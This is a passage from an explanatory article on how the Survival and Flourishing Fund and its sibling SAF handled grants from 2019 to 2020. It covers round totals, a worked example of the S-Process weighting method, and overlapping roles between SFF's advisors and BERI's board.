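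SFF keeps its money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity that holds such accounts for many donors. The foundation legally owns the money and normally pays the grants that SFF's advisors recommend, after checking that the recipient is eligible. A DAF avoids BERI's problem of having a dominant donor, because even a gift of several million dollars is a small part of what a large community foundation receives. The advisors also don't have to run a charity with its own board, accounts and tax returns.

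Apart from this account, SFF was mostly a website and a procedure. It calls itself a "virtual fund" that organizes applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. Volunteers ran it in 2020.

Applicants also needed a charity to accept the grant on their behalf, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked them to name it in the *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020). For example, LessWrong used CFAR, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, used MIRI. SFF also asked for an organization chart, a budget and a list of salaries without names. It asked applicants which other funders had turned them down and invited them to guess why.

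### SAF and grants to individuals

SFF could not easily take over Project Grants. American law puts a penalty tax on grants from a donor-advised fund (DAF) to individuals, which is probably why SFF generally didn't make them. In January 2020, *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th* (Habryka, 2020) announced the next round. At that point SFF had some early plans for funding individuals but nothing definite. By September 2020 it was directing people without a receiving charity to its sibling organization, Survival and Flourishing (SAF).

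SAF was a sponsored project of the charity Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, according to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, a notice on an effective altruism website. A sponsored project typically has no charitable status of its own. The sponsor accepts donations for it, makes its payments and takes legal responsibility for them. SAF could therefore support individuals without using a DAF. It generally left the funding of American public charities to SFF. The two had similar missions and overlapping leadership but no formal relationship. SAF later changed its name to Survival and Flourishing Projects, as the edit history of the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* entry shows.

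SFF's list of grants shows SAF as a source only once across 2019 and 2020. In late 2020, SAF gave the University of Oxford $218,000 for the Research Scholars Programme, through which FHI employed early-career researchers. The grant went to a university rather than a person, but it was still within SAF's general rule because Oxford is not an American public charity.

SFF originally planned to make this grant itself. Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists SFF as the source. With the $218,000 included, SFF's grants in that round total $650,000, the same as in the round before. SFF had probably set aside $650,000 for each round and later arranged for SAF to pay Oxford.

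Individuals could also receive money through a charity that agreed to accept it for them. In early 2020 Tallinn gave Johns Hopkins University $30,000 so that Milan Griffes, who had shared BERI's notice the year before, could study for a master's degree in mental health.

### The first four rounds

SFF held two rounds in 2019 and two in 2020. Tallinn joined the second round as a Funder in his own right and gave money directly to the recipients' charities. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, joined in 2020.

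| Round | SFF's DAF | SAF | Tallinn directly | McCaleb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $880,000 | – | – | – | $880,000 |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $920,000 | – | $1,090,000 | – | $2,010,000 |
| 2020, first half | $650,000 | – | $920,000 | $250,000 | $1,820,000 |
| 2020, second half | $432,000 | $218,000 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 | $3,605,000 |
| All four | $2,882,000 | $218,000 | $4,715,000 | $500,000 | $8,315,000 |

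These totals are sums of the individual grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists. Its running list leaves out Tallinn's grants from the end of 2019, which appear only in SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). SFF warned that some recommended grants might fall through, so the sums paid may differ slightly.

Tallinn's direct grants exceeded SFF's in every round he joined. His running total passed SFF's in the second half of 2020, when he provided three quarters of the money. SFF's DAF made no grants in either 2021 round, while Tallinn gave about $9.5 million in the first.

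BERI's money had mostly run out well before then. By the end of 2019 SFF had recommended $1.8 million in grants, nearly all of the $2 million or so it started with. It recommended almost $1.1 million more from the DAF in 2020. Unless several grants fell through, roughly $900,000 must have come from another source, which SFF doesn't identify.

Direct giving also moved the final decision on grants from BERI's board to Tallinn, who as a Funder took advice from other people.

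SFF made six grants in its first round, totaling $880,000. More than half of the money, $500,000, went to three projects that BERI had already supported: LessWrong ($260,000), the Future of Life Institute ($130,000) and CFAR ($110,000). The largest grant, $280,000, went to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and CSER received the rest.

The next round was much more varied. The Longevity Research Institute received the most, $300,000 from SFF and Tallinn together. SFF also gave $100,000 to a meditation project called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, $60,000 to the Charter Cities Institute and $30,000 to the Earth Law Center. SFF had a broader aim than BERI, as its name suggests, and these grants were not closely related to preventing human extinction.

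MIRI and CFAR, including LessWrong, received about 26% of the money over the four rounds, compared with 93% of the organizational grants that BERI is known to have announced. They were still among the largest recipients. In 2020, the three Funders together gave MIRI $883,000 and CFAR $254,000 for itself. CFAR had planned to ask SFF for $225,000 a year. Leverage Research, about which Critch had asked for testimonials in 2018, received $80,000 from Tallinn in early 2020.

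### How the S-Process works

SFF and Tallinn used a new grantmaking method in the last quarter of 2019. They called it the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because participants used a spreadsheet to simulate what would happen if the Funders deferred to different people. Six people, called Recommenders, evaluated the applicants.

Each Recommender began by estimating the marginal utility of a grant to each applicant, or how much good an additional dollar would do. This usually falls as the grant grows. The first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher, and the next $50,000 for a nicer office. Recommenders therefore entered a function for each applicant in the spreadsheet rather than a single score. In the late 2020 round, they also discussed the applications with one another and revised their functions as they did so.

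Each Funder then similarly specified how valuable it would be to let each Recommender direct more of the money. These functions determined each Recommender's weight, and Tallinn and SFF could trust different Recommenders. The spreadsheet combined all the functions into suggested grants, and the Funders could adjust the amounts before finalizing them.

A simplified, invented example shows how this differs from averaging. A Funder has $100,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Ann and Bob, equally, so each directs $50,000. The two applicants are a risky research project and a reliable conference. Ann and Bob estimate how much good each dollar would do as follows.

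| | Research project, first $40,000 | Research project, beyond $40,000 | Conference, up to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 5 |

If the Funder followed the averages, the conference would get all $100,000, because its average is 5 and the research project's is 4. When Ann and Bob each direct half the money, Ann gives $40,000 to the research project. Beyond that point she prefers the conference, so it gets her remaining $10,000 and all of Bob's $50,000. The research project ends up with $40,000 even though Bob thinks it nearly worthless. If the Funder trusted Bob more and let him direct $80,000, Ann would give her $20,000 to the research project and the conference would get the rest.

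SFF designed the process to favor applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. This makes sense if the best projects often look strange to most people, since a committee that averages its scores may never fund them. The drawback is that one enthusiastic Recommender can get a bad project funded. For example, if Bob is right about the research project, the Funder has wasted $40,000 because of Ann.

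The method also removes an incentive to exaggerate, which members of Open Philanthropy's committee had when it averaged their votes. When Ann directs her own share, giving the research project a 20 has the same effect as giving it a 7. But she still has a reason to understate the value of anything Bob will pay for anyway, so she can save her share for her own favorites.

Each Recommender could also veto the group's public endorsement of any grant. In the example, Bob could keep the research project off the published list of recommendations but not stop the Funder from paying for it. BERI's rules for Project Grants were stricter, because its board could refuse a grant altogether.

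The veto protected Recommenders from seeming to endorse something they objected to, but it could also hide grants from the public. SFF promised to eventually publish all of its own grants, including any that a Recommender had vetoed. It made no such promise for Tallinn's direct grants, which soon exceeded SFF's own.

Like BERI, SFF published little about its reasons. Its 2019 announcement listed every grant's purpose as general support. Recommenders could publish their own estimates if they protected the applicants' privacy and the identity of anonymous colleagues. Five of the six Recommenders let SFF name them in 2019, but only two of six did in late 2020.

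### The same people on both sides

After the grants left BERI, some of the same people continued to shape them. Critch oversaw the hand-off, established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process. He was also a Recommender in the 2019 round, along with Habryka, Alex Flint, Alex Zhu and Eric Rogstad.

By 2021 Critch and Rogstad were SFF's two advisors. If they already had that role in 2019, they probably decided how much weight each Recommender, including themselves, had in allocating SFF's money. Tallinn set his own weights, so he could give them less influence over his direct grants.

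BERI began to receive money through the process it had paid to start. Tallinn gave it $20,000 in early 2020 for its work with CSER. Later that year he gave it $247,000, which CHAI (2020) reported was for BERI's work with CHAI. By the end of 2021, Tallinn and McCaleb had given BERI about $1.6 million through SFF's rounds, mostly for its collaborations with university groups. That total excludes $270,000 that BERI accepted on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

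In 2021 an online post described SFF as a fund advised by the members of BERI's board. A commenter from BERI, very probably Sawyer Bernath, corrected this. Bernath had run BERI since 2020, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organization. The commenter said that SFF's advisors were Critch and Rogstad, while BERI's directors were Critch, Bernath and a third person who had replaced Rogstad earlier that year. The commenter had never taken part in SFF's work and thought doing so would be "a major conflict of interest", because BERI received so much money through SFF's rounds. The writer fixed the post.

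The correction was right, though the mistake was understandable because SFF's two advisors had apparently held two of the three seats on BERI's board until Rogstad left. The commenter's own standard also applied to Critch, who was still a director of BERI and an advisor to SFF.

Rogstad was one of the two named Recommenders in late 2020, when BERI received the $247,000, and he was very probably still on BERI's board. He may not have taken part in evaluating BERI, but SFF described no conflict-of-interest rule when it announced that round or the 2019 one, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he had.

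Critch's research benefited too. CHAI, where he worked, received the largest grant of late 2020, which was $779,000 according to SFF and $799,000 according to CHAI. In the first half of 2021 Tallinn gave $898,000 for Critch's work there. Tallinn was giving his own money and had known Critch for years, so he was well placed to take the connection into account. Other applicants competing for the same money were not, because they could not see who had evaluated whom.

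### The position in 2026

SFF expects its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the upper end of its original estimate. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are together giving BERI $549,000 in general support, according to SFF. CFAR, once the largest known recipient of BERI's grants, is receiving $5,000.
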